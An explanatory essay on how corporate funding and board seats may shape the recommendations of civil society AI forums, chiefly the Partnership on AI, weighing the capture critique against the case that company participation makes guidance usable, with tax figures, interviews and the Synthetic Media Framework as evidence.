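# How corporate sponsorship shapes the recommendations of civil society AI forums

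## What AI forums are and how companies pay for them

An AI forum is a standing body or convened process in which civil society groups, usually together with companies and academics, produce recommendations on artificial intelligence. Civil society groups are organisations outside government and business, such as charities, rights groups, professional associations and think tanks. A process that includes several sectors is called multistakeholder. The recommendations take the form of guidelines for developers, white papers or comments on draft rules. They are not binding, but officials read them. In 2024 five US federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST and the State Department, cited work by the Partnership on AI (PAI), probably the best-known forum of this kind, according to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

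AI forums need money for staff, research and meetings, and much of it comes from the companies their advice is about. Corporate sponsorship means money or paid-for resources that a company gives to a forum or its members. Observers disagree sharply about its effects. Some see capture, in which a body meant to serve the public serves the industry it advises on or oversees. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2020 after concluding that its membership was not changing the companies. Others argue that company money and seats make a forum's advice usable, because companies act on advice they helped to write. Still others say that every funder has interests, including foundations and governments, and that companies are only the most visible case. Which view is right depends a good deal on how the money reaches a forum and what a sponsor can do about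 a draft it dislikes.

### Four kinds of forum

PAI is a membership body. Organisations apply to join, its staff convene them, and PAI publishes the guidance under its own name. At the end of 2024 it had 128 partners in 16 countries. One example of its guidance is the Synthetic Media Framework, a set of recommended practices for AI-generated images, audio and video. Companies and charities sign up as supporters, and each must then write a public case study on how it applied the practices. PAI published 16 of these in 2024, including ones from OpenAI, Meta, the BBC and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video.

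Governments convene forums too. In August 2025 the United Nations set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give advice and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for debate among member states and other interested parties, according to PYMNTS's *UN Creates Two Mechanisms for Global Governance of AI*. In these forums the convening government or agency picks the people and sets the questions, so a company can buy less influence. It can still have some if one of its employees sits on the panel.

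Some forums are events that companies sponsor, and others hold such events. AI4ALL, a US charity that trains young people for AI careers and is a PAI partner, runs an annual symposium and has a Future of AI Education Council that writes white papers. It sells companies tiered packages that include access to both.

The last group is initiatives that companies fund jointly with others. Current AI, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, started with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies. PR Newswire's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) named Google and Salesforce among the funders and partners. The founders hope to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI only marginally fits the definition, because it pays for projects and does not write recommendations. But pooled funds like it make corporate money harder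 to trace. A charity that takes a grant from one can truthfully say that its money came from a public-interest partnership, and a reader would have to check who funds the partnership to find Google.

The Frontier Model Forum falls outside the definition despite its name, because it was openly set up as a club of companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic announced it in July 2023 and later added a safety research fund of more than $10 million, according to Neowin's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic start a $10 million AI safety fund*. A front group, at the other extreme, appears independent but was created or is directed by an interested party. PAI is not a front group in that sense, since its corporate founders have never hidden their part in it.

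### How the money gets in

The simplest way for a company to fund a forum is to pay annual membership dues. In return, it gets meetings, early drafts and contact with the other members. Under the rules in Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, each for-profit partner makes an annual charitable contribution. The rules name no such payment for charities and universities, which can therefore join without paying. A company that pays dues cannot dictate the guidance, but it can leave, and the staff who have budgeted for its money know that.

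General operating support goes to an organisation as a whole and is not tied to a project. Charities like it because they can spend it on anything. PAI also treats it as a safeguard. Its "primary corporate funding" always takes this form, legally a gift with no earmark, so that no company can steer the agenda or a particular programme. This does prevent donors from picking projects, but general support also pays the salaries, so losing a large general donor would shrink the whole organisation, while losing a project grant would end only that project. The rule therefore removes a sponsor's control over topics but not its power to withdraw. The rules alone don't show whether any company has ever used that power at PAI.

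The funder of a project grant chooses the question, or at least chooses among the questions on offer. The clearest PAI example comes from a foundation. Ford Foundation's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society* records a grant of $100,000, for April 2025 to March 2026, towards a "Roadmap for an Accountable AI Ecosystem" focused on auditing, disclosure and standards for open models. Ford lists this as "core support", although it pays for one named roadmap, so a grant's label is not a reliable guide to its terms. A company's project grant would work the same way.

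Event sponsorship gives companies influence over who takes part in events. AI4ALL's *Corporate Partnerships Prospectus* (2026) offers companies priority for panels, roundtables, salons and private dinners, plus early access to its council's white papers. For $100,000 a company gets the lower-tier benefits along with résumé books of recent graduates. Most of this is recruitment and fairly harmless. The early access to white papers is more notable because it lets companies object to a paper before the public sees it, although the prospectus doesn't promise them a right to edit the text. Co-hosting is similar to sponsorship. In 2024 PAI ran a workshop with GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, where more than 50 experts discussed safeguards for open foundation models (large models that anyone can download and adapt). GitHub has an obvious stake in how strict such safeguards are,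 but it also knows a lot about open software, which is presumably why PAI wanted it there.

A company can also second employees to a forum, where they work while the company keeps paying their salaries. This lets the company take part in drafting and hear internal discussions. Full secondments are hard to trace because the forum's accounts may not show them, but milder versions are easy to find. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists nearly all the directors as unpaid, typically working an hour a week, so in effect their employers pay for their time. The filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show that in 2017 PAI's board treasurer, Verity Harding of DeepMind, and its secretary, Frank Torres of Microsoft, were both unpaid. PAI had no executive director for part of that year.

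Finally, a company can fund the groups that take part in a forum. AI4ALL lists Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, among the funders it thanks for $250,000 or more. That money does not pass through PAI, and PAI's rules on earmarking do not cover it. AI4ALL teaches students, so this gift probably has little bearing on what PAI recommends about, say, deepfakes. Such funding would matter more if the recipient might otherwise object to a draft, or could not afford to send anyone to the working groups without the grant. A sponsor with enough grantees could strongly influence which charities take part.

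### Three things the money could do

Money from any of these routes might change a forum's advice in three different ways, and people who argue about sponsorship often switch between them without noticing.

The influence effect occurs when money changes what an organisation says. For example, a charity might call for compulsory labels on AI-generated video, win a large grant from a video platform, and a year later recommend voluntary labels, with no new evidence to explain the switch.

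In the selection effect, companies fund organisations that already agree with them, and those organisations are then heard more. For example, a company that opposes licensing for AI developers might pay for two more analysts at a think tank that has always opposed licensing, and the think tank then appears at every hearing. Its views are sincere and would have been the same without the grant, but legislators hear them more often than those of unfunded opponents.

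The agenda effect is the influence of sponsorship on which questions a forum takes up, as distinct from what it says about them. For example, a forum with funding for work on deepfakes might publish three stern reports on deepfakes and nothing on the electricity that data centres use. This can happen even if everything in the reports is correct.

When the head of a forum says that no funder has ever told the staff what to write, that is evidence only against the influence effect. Under selection or agenda effects, staff would be expected to be sincere and completely free to reach their own conclusions.

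### The Partnership on AI in detail

Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Google founded PAI in the autumn of 2016. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) called it "an industry-led attempt to get ahead of" the social and economic problems of AI. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reported that Apple joined a few months later as another founder, and that Tom Gruber, who worked on its assistant Siri, took a seat on the first board along with six other new members. Nearly two dozen more members followed in 2017, including companies such as Intel, Salesforce and SAP, and nonprofits such as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and OpenAI. The founding companies funded PAI's start with multi-year grants.

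PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. The first board had six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing one seat. The directors approve the overall research and strategic framework and vote on every application to become a partner, but they do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. PAI says this is to stop directors from controlling its recommendations, including those that run against the founding companies' profits.

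That last rule protects against the influence effect. The board's two remaining powers relate to the other effects, since the strategic framework determines what PAI works on and the vote on applications determines who gets in. Companies hold half the votes on both. If decisions need a majority, companies voting together can block a proposal but can't pass one without other votes. No public record shows them using this veto.

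The equal split sorts directors by whether their employer makes a profit, not by whether it pays PAI. Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation, which funds PAI, joined the board on the nonprofit side in 2024. If the split is exactly equal and every company on the board contributes, then directors from funding organisations hold more than half the seats. The split also does not govern who chairs the board. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair in every filing from 2017 to 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple followed him. The position did not pass to someone from outside the founding companies until 2026, when Partnership on AI announced Jatin Aythora of the BBC as chair.

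Founding companies tend to keep their board seats. When three directors left in August 2025, an IBM executive replaced the IBM director, a Google DeepMind executive replaced the DeepMind director, and Christina Colclough, a workers' rights advocate, took the third seat. The new IBM director, Roslyn Docktor, runs the company's public policy agenda, according to Partnership on AI. She replaced Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher. This is only one appointment, but a company's policy chief has a more direct professional interest than a researcher in what policymakers hear.

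The word "primary" also leaves a gap in the rule against earmarks. In December 2024 Microsoft gave PAI money earmarked for a fund to support an international body of experts that would advise PAI and "inform PAI's agenda-setting and impact" (Partnership on AI, 2024). The announcement did not state the amount. It quoted Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, who also sits on PAI's board. On paper, this is a very direct way for a sponsor to influence the agenda, because a company on the board pays for the body that helps decide what to study.

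Partnership on AI (PAI) launched the SAIGE Council in October 2025 with 13 inaugural members. Three work for companies that build AI (Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face), most of the rest are academics, and PAI's chief executive chairs it. Its five areas of focus include labour and environmental impact, which a technology company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to choose. The case shows that a company can pay for part of PAI's agenda-setting under the existing rules, but not that Microsoft got an agenda it preferred.

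The tax filings give the scale of all this. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | 7.24 |

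In its first two years PAI took in $17.7 million and spent under $4 million. It then ran a deficit for five years in a row and used up about $7.3 million of its savings. Reserves matter for independence because an organisation with several years' money in the bank can withstand losing a donor. PAI could have done so in 2018, but by the end of 2024 its net assets covered a little over ten months of spending, so it now depends more on donors renewing each year.

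PAI reported that 80% of its 2024 revenue was corporate, 14% philanthropic and 6% other. Total revenue on its tax return was $9,023,889, so an estimated $7.2 million came from companies, or about $6.7 million if the 80% applies only to gifts and excludes rent and interest. The split should be treated with caution because PAI printed the same three percentages for its spending by category, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. It is at least plausible, since rent, interest and miscellaneous income made up 7% of revenue on the tax return, close to the 6% PAI reported as "other".

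The same return also gives some indication of how concentrated the giving is. A US public charity must show that it does not depend on a few donors, and the test separates out whatever each large donor gave above 2% of the charity's total support over five years. For PAI, that threshold was about $700,000. PAI received $33.3 million in contributions between 2020 and 2024, of which $15.0 million was the portion of large gifts above the threshold. PAI passes the test, with 52% of its support counting as public against a required third, but a few donors supply a large part of its money. The return does not show whether they are companies or foundations, and the posted copy has no list of contributors.

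Partnership on AI (PAI) names its funders on its governance page, and its disclosure has improved. An older version of the page, which PAI still hosts, listed six foundations and no companies under "current funders", although the text above the list mentioned corporate contributions. The current page has separate headings for foundations and companies, but it still doesn't show how much each donor gave.

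For 2025, Partnership on AI reported a very different mix of 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic funding. The report gives no total, so these shares can't be converted into dollars. If companies had kept giving $7.2 million, foundations would have needed to give about $6.4 million to reach 47%, some five times their 2024 level. Foundations certainly gave more. MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists $750,000 in 2025 for a little over three years, and Partnership on AI announced another $500,000 from a coalition of foundations in 2026. But a fivefold rise would take many more grants of that size, so my best guess is that company giving fell as well. The 2025 tax return should show whether it did.

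Roughly 20 of PAI's 128 partners in 2024 were companies, about one in six, but companies supplied about 80% of its income. PAI is therefore both a coalition of charities and universities with some firms attached and an industry-funded body, so members and funders need separate counts. The lists also overlap. Google, DeepMind and Google.org appear as three partners in 2025. Eight grant-making foundations and corporate giving arms, including Ford and MacArthur, joined that year, so some of the new "members" are really funders. A nonprofit can also belong to the industry side in all but tax status. For example, one long-standing partner, Software.org, is the foundation of the software companies' trade association, BSA.

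## The view that sponsorship captures the forum

Rodrigo Ochigame, a proponent of this view, spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to PAI. He stopped in August 2019 after the lab's director, Joichi Ito, acknowledged taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December, Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept, argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits on their products, and that universities and charities had lent them credibility by taking part. On this view, company money and seats make a forum serve the industry it advises, whatever its staff intend.

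### Three kinds of regulation

Ochigame divides government approaches to regulating a technology into three kinds. With no regulation, companies choose whether to follow ethical principles. Moderate regulation encourages or requires technical adjustments that don't cut much into profits, such as tests for bias. Restrictive regulation limits or bans the technology's use. He says companies tend to support no regulation or moderate regulation and oppose restriction, and gives facial recognition as an example. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that required bias tests. A big company may prefer a mild law to no law because it can afford a compliance team.

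If Ochigame is right, a captured forum could be sincerely worried about discrimination and publish critical, detailed papers that never address whether anyone should sell the product, so it would not sound like an industry lobby. Strict guidance on testing is therefore no evidence against capture in his sense, which is mostly an effect on the forum's agenda.

Ochigame gives an example of how this can happen without anyone changing their mind. In 2017 he interviewed Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. She told him that discriminatory advertising had long troubled her. Microsoft managers encouraged her to work on it because the company was building a new advertising system and wanted to offer a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes her intentions were honest. The company put resources behind a concern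 she already had because it suited the company's interests.

The capture view depends largely on whether the public interest requires restricting AI. Ochigame has volunteered for Critical Resistance, a group that wants to abolish prisons, and his research at the Media Lab led him to oppose any use of algorithms in pretrial detention decisions. Someone who thinks bias testing is the right answer for most AI systems could read the same forum papers and find nothing missing. An honest adviser who opposes bans would write much the same text as a captured one, so readers can't tell from the text alone which of them wrote it.

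Critics often call the result "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety while doing little about either. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, made the charge some months before Ochigame. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he accused companies of building an "industry" of ethics washing to create the illusion of action and stall real regulation. Ochigame's version does not depend on proving such a motive, which is hard to do. He reports that Ito discussed the "whitewashing" problem with Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was PAI's founding co-chair, and that both men said they had started with nobler aims. Ito wrote of PAI, "I think it's just taking the trajectory that these things take." Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

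### The argument in steps

Ochigame does not set his case out as a list, but it needs four premises:

1. The sponsors make money when AI is deployed.
2. The forum depends on the sponsors.
3. The forum publishes what its members can agree on, and companies won't agree to ban their own products.
4. The charities and universities on the member list make the result look like independent advice.

If all four hold, officials receive advice that industry can accept and believe that civil society wrote it. Ochigame concluded that nonprofit members should "quit PAI, make a public statement, and form a counter alliance". He and his colleagues urged Ito to do this in December 2018, but the Media Lab stayed in PAI.

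Sponsors' commercial interest is well documented, though it varies by product. In 2019 Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated in the facial recognition market. None of PAI's major firms sold software for pretrial detention, and Ochigame thinks this made it easier for PAI to concede some points to critics in its statement on California's bail bill. The capture view should therefore predict weak advice on products that sponsors sell, but not on other subjects.

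PAI also depends on companies for most of its revenue, and proponents of this view infer that its staff defer to them. No public record shows a PAI sponsor threatening to withdraw over a draft. The closest evidence is Ito's complaint, in a private message to the hedge fund manager David Siegel, that "they water down stuff we try to say" about algorithms that don't work well. This is first-hand testimony from a member, and he had no obvious reason to invent it. But "they" could be PAI's staff, the companies or other nonprofits. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because PAI rarely reveals which members contributed to the position papers its staff write, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*.

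The argument depends mostly on the premise about agreement, which is only partly documented. PAI's rules on directors give no company a formal veto over a sentence, so the filter would have to be informal. Staff who want 128 partners to stay will tend to avoid a sentence that would make ten of them leave. That is plausible, but the filter would work almost as well if the companies paid nothing, since a company with a seat would object to a ban on its product whether or not it paid. This part of the argument is therefore about membership, not sponsorship. A defender can reply that the money explains why the seats are permanent, because a forum that gets most of its income from companies can't easily ask them to leave.

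One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote in an internal email that the presence of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), MIT and other nonprofits in PAI "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", and that no nonprofit had any power there. This is a well-placed insider's opinion, and nobody seems to have tested whether officials trust a PAI paper more because the ACLU is a member. PAI plainly wants officials to listen, and in April 2018 its executive director described it to a US House of Representatives committee as "a resource to policymakers".

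### Why Access Now left

Access Now's resignation in October 2020 is the best evidence for the premise about agreement, because Access Now joined with high hopes and stayed for about a year. It was willing to talk with companies, and one of its staff already sat on the European Union's expert group on AI. When it joined PAI, Access Now wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that it wanted binding safeguards, enforcement and a balanced mix of business and civil society.

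Access Now gave three main reasons in its resignation letter. First, it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". Second, it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Third, the members disagreed so radically that PAI's outputs were of little use to it. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines instead of approaches based on ethics, risk or sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It recognised that PAI outputs "cannot match or be brought in line with" that position.

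This fits Ochigame's scheme closely. Access Now wanted restrictive regulation, joined a forum with the companies concerned, and concluded that the forum could not produce it. But its complaint was about disagreement among members. It did not mention money or allege that sponsors dictated or edited any text. A forum with the same companies as members, but funded entirely by foundations, might have disappointed it in the same way.

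The letter is also only one member's account. Access Now gave no figures for the shrinking role of civil society and named no company that had ignored its advice. Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that PAI worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. Both accounts could be true if the adjustments were small or slow, but neither side published anything that would let an outsider check its claim.

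### The comparison with tobacco

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2020) applied the argument about forums to universities in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They pointed out that governments rely on academics for advice on AI, so companies that pay academics may shape that advice. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit friendly scientists. They used the literature on tobacco to identify four purposes that funding academia served for cigarette companies: to look socially responsible, to influence the events and decisions of funded universities, to steer the questions scientists asked, and to find sympathetic academics to use in public debate. They then looked for something similar among large technology companies.

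"The Grey Hoodie Project" describes the Partnership on AI (PAI) as a way for technology companies to look responsible, and compares it to the research council that cigarette companies set up in 1954. That council funded plenty of good science, but mostly on subjects other than the harm done by smoking. The parallel is loose, because nonprofit directors hold half of PAI's board seats and PAI publishes on AI's harms.

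Their closest evidence on forums concerns conferences. Google sponsored FAccT, a leading academic conference on the social effects of computing, in all three years they checked, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two. At NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a big technology company. The exception had four heads of AI from big banks among its organisers. They also cite the journalist Rana Foroohar's account of a conference that Google sponsored and planned to shift the antitrust debate, to which it invited a "token Google critic, capable of giving some semblance of balance". This is about the clearest documented instance of a sponsor using a critic for legitimacy, though the event was Google's own and not a standing forum.

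People often quote the study's finding that 58% of AI ethics faculty have received funding from big technology companies. The Abdallas examined tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They searched each person's website and published CV for grants or awards from any of 14 companies at any point in their career. They counted anyone with at least one paper on AI ethics or societal impact between January 2015 and April 2020 as ethics faculty. They marked people as unknown if their websites had too little information.

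| Faculty group | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |
| All AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |

The 58% figure is 19 of the 33 ethics faculty whose funding was known. Another 16 had unknown funding, so the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected in the field, and the Abdallas warn against generalising from them. When they added graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, the number of ethics faculty with some financial tie rose to 32 of the 33.

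The figure shows that company money is common among these academics. Showing its effect would require comparing the work of funded and unfunded scholars, or of the same scholars before and after a grant, and the Abdallas did neither. The table also gives a small reason to doubt that companies were targeting ethicists, since ethics faculty were no more likely to have funding than AI faculty in general. Outside AI, the share was 44% (29 of 66). Companies seem to have favored AI faculty, as one would expect if they mostly wanted technical research and future employees.

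The Abdallas acknowledge that they can't prove companies intend to influence academia. In tobacco's case, the proof came from internal documents made public through litigation, and no such documents exist for technology companies. They claim that incentives bias research whatever the funder intends. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because early academic readers could not see how funding might sway them. That is a fair way to get attention, but the reaction comes from decades of lies about a lethal product, and it does not strengthen the case about AI.

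### Interviews and news coverage

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so influence alone does not count as capture. The study draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics, think tank experts and others who work on AI policy. Most interviewees were American, and none was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each of them a table of possible channels of industry influence and asked which mattered most.

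Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, academic capture in 10, the management of information in nine, and the media and the social or technical status of industry figures in seven each. Donations and gifts came up in only four. Because the interviewees chose from a prepared list, the counts roughly indicate what worried them and do not measure how much influence each channel has.

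Some of the interview evidence supports Ochigame. A former congressional staffer said that companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. A British think tank expert added that turning a political issue into a technical discipline sidelines civil society groups that have a stake in it. This is how moderate regulation would seem like the only serious topic. The former staffer also described the selection effect, in which companies support people whose sincere commitments already match theirs, "rather than paying them to change their view". Several interviewees thought that what happens in universities could happen in think tanks too.

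Most of the interviewees nevertheless did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many were uneasy about the level of industry influence. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that it was. They studied government policy, so applying their channels of influence to forums is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable for agenda-setting, since forums exist largely to set agendas.

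The view has hardened since then. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture, several of which occur in or around forums: ethics washing, corporate sponsorship of events, funding of research and education, and consortia that set standards without other affected groups. They then labelled 100 news articles and found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits, and 64 of those contained at least one mechanism.

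These numbers are less alarming than they look. Birhane and colleagues count lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether or not it works, and they also count public complaints about unfair rules, so almost any report of a company taking part in politics adds to the total. Few of the 249 instances would count under Wei and colleagues' definition without evidence of a bad outcome. The labels were also hard to apply. Two annotators working separately chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not establish causal effects on regulation. Their most relevant example for forums is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which people from industry helped to draft. They cite critics who say that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human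 rights became optional.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, treats the risk of capture as a reason for less hasty regulation rather than tougher rules. It argues that officials who know little about AI turn to the dominant companies for expertise, so rules made in a hurry may serve those companies. Ochigame would ban the product and keep the companies out of the drafting. Both positions share a premise about dependence on industry, but they differ on whether governments can write restrictive rules without industry's help.

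### The critics who stay

Many of the industry's critics still belong to PAI, which is odd if it is captured. *PAI annual report 2025* (Partnership on AI, 2026) lists the ACLU, the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Data & Society and ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, as partners. These organisations have other sources of money and don't need PAI's approval. Some have belonged for years. Ada Lovelace and Data Privacy Brazil are on the 2025 list but not on an older, undated list from Partnership on AI, so critics are still joining. They probably join for access. Carol Rose, executive director of the ACLU of Massachusetts, wrote that it was pleased to have "a seat at the table" with the people who will shape AI. The Windfall Trust, a newer partner that works on sharing the economic gains from AI, pointed to PAI's reach across industry, labour and civil society in a statement that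 Partnership on AI published.

AI Now is a particularly awkward case for the capture view, because neither its early industry funding nor its PAI membership seems to have silenced it. In 2019 Ochigame listed it among the bodies that industry had helped to create, with a Microsoft researcher as co-founder and some funding from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. It then became one of the industry's harshest critics. In 2025 it publicised the People's AI Action Plan, whose backers accused "Big Tech interests" of writing the White House's plan, and Birhane and colleagues cite it as an example of resistance to capture.

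Ochigame's colleagues answered this by saying that respected critics are exactly what a captured forum needs on its list. The answer is consistent, but it makes membership useless as evidence, because critics who leave are taken to have seen through the forum and critics who stay are taken to be lending it their good name. The capture view needs evidence about whether a critic inside PAI ever got a demand for a ban into one of the forum's papers or had to publish it elsewhere. A group can say whatever it likes under its own name while the joint paper stays moderate, so the critics' continued independence counts against the claimed influence on members but not against the premise about agreement.

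Some rights groups did leave. The Electronic Frontier Foundation is on the older list but not the 2025 one. Axios' *Google, Facebook's AI group adds new members* (2017) described its arrival that year as a sign of coming fights over privacy and discrimination. Human Rights Watch, another early member, is on neither list. The lists don't show whether these groups left for the same reasons as Access Now, and Samsung, McKinsey and the New York Times also disappeared between the two.

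## The view that company money and seats make the advice usable

If a forum recommends that image generators mark their output, the recommendation has no effect until the companies that make the generators follow it. Supporters of corporate participation therefore want those companies to take part while the forum writes its advice, and usually accept their funding the forum too. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024), written by two employees of the Partnership on AI (PAI), quotes the AI video company Synthesia as saying that "no single stakeholder can enact system-level change without public-private collaboration".

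### What the case needs to be true

The first argument for this view is that companies know things about their products that outsiders can't easily find out. In a case study it wrote for PAI, OpenAI (2024) compared ways of marking pictures from DALL·E, its image generator. Metadata, information stored in the file about its origin, disappears when someone takes a screenshot. OpenAI's own classifier, a program that judges whether a picture came from DALL·E, was over 99% accurate in internal tests on unmodified pictures and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping. A charity could discover the screenshot problem by itself, but not the accuracy of an unreleased tool. This knowledge can improve a forum's advice only if companies share awkward findings as well as convenient ones.

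Supporters also expect companies to follow rules they helped to write. That is plausible, but a company might comply because drafting persuaded it to do something it would otherwise have refused, or because it made sure the draft contained only what it already planned to do. The case for participation depends on the first happening fairly often.

Company contributions let PAI admit charities without charging them dues, and many small groups would presumably stay away if they had to pay. But charities must still pay the staff they send to meetings. While PAI was drafting its guidance on AI-generated media, between January 2022 and January 2023, its steering committee and its working group each met every two weeks. A forum can therefore be open to everyone and still get most of its input from organisations with staff to spare.

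The view depends most on companies changing their conduct because of the forum. If they don't, the knowledge and the free places produce well-informed advice that nobody follows. Access Now's resignation weakens the view most on this point, because the group reported seeing no such change.

### What participants told a PAI researcher

Leibowicz's *Regulating Reality* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to ask the people involved. She interviewed 23 people for an hour each. Thirteen came from organisations that had taken part in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, PAI's Synthetic Media Framework, or both. PAI helped to govern the challenge, a contest for programs that spot AI-made video. Of the thirteen, seven came from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were policymakers who had not taken part in either project, six from North America and four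 from Europe.

Claire Leibowicz led both projects and works full time at PAI. She discloses this prominently, along with her professional ties to many of the interviewees. She says she did the research in her own time, as an Oxford doctoral student, without editorial oversight from PAI. Because of her position, interviewees were probably franker with her on some subjects and more polite on others.

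The interviewees thought that trust between people made cooperation possible. A media executive said that when enough trust builds up, "you can focus on solving problems, not taking corporate positions". A civil society participant wanted "early and ongoing" conversations, so that people felt able to go a little beyond their employer's line. This is an argument for a standing forum over a one-off consultation, because a company's engineer is unlikely to admit a weakness to a critic at their first meeting.

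Another civil society participant said PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy" but that there was "just enough distance", because PAI would lose its identity if it did too much for industry. Leibowicz reports that PAI's independence was a key reason for taking part, but she quotes only this interviewee on the point.

Interviewees were much less positive about whether voluntary guidance changes anything. Some called it a useful first step that lawmakers could build on, and one policymaker valued civil society's part in setting the "rules of the road". Another said that "voluntary commitments are all bogus". The most damaging testimony came from an industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments and said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind, let alone collective action", although they helped reveal the signatories' motives. This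 participant was also surprised by how hard it was to get even minimal agreement among companies.

This result gives the central claim only weak support, given who was in the sample. People who joined PAI's projects were likely to believe in them, as Leibowicz acknowledges, and several others she approached declined because of constraints from their employers. Her prepared questions covered what participants had learned, how to label media and what stood in the way, but not whether an employer had changed a product or policy because of PAI, or whether anyone had softened a demand to keep a sponsor. Interviewees could have raised either subject, but because they weren't all asked, the study can't show how many had seen either happen.

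### The Synthetic Media Framework

Partnership on AI (PAI) launched its framework, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, in February 2023 after consulting more than 50 organisations. It defines synthetic media to include realistic material that someone has generated or modified, usually with AI. Its recommendations cover builders of the tools, creators who use them, and distributors such as broadcasters and social media platforms. They concern consent, transparency and above all disclosure, which here means telling people that a piece of media is synthetic. (Elsewhere in the debate on sponsorship, the word refers to publishing who paid.) Disclosure of synthetic media can be direct, such as a label viewers can see, or indirect, such as a hidden watermark or signed metadata inside the file.

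PAI staff had the final word on the language, and PAI deliberately limited policymakers' role in the drafting. Much of the wording is loose. For example, builders should make "best efforts" to add indirect disclosure. Distributors should disclose user-posted synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it, so a platform with poor detection could label very little and still comply. PAI compares the document to a constitution and does not audit or certify anyone.

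The commitment PAI could enforce was supporters' promise to write a case study every year. The 18 organisations that signed up can be roughly sorted into 11 companies (Adobe, Bumble, D-ID, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and Truepic), two public broadcasters, and five charities or academic groups. All 18 have delivered a case study, but PAI lists only one from each, including the ten that joined at the launch, so the yearly duty seems to have lapsed. When PAI released the last three cases, it described them as the final round of the collection in its current format.

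The case studies show that organisations used the Framework to think through real decisions. The BBC used AI to swap the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, and told viewers so in the narration and captions. CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, considered using AI to disguise a news source but decided against it, partly because audiences were not yet familiar with the technology. Both decisions are consistent with the Framework, so it is hard to say that the Framework caused either.

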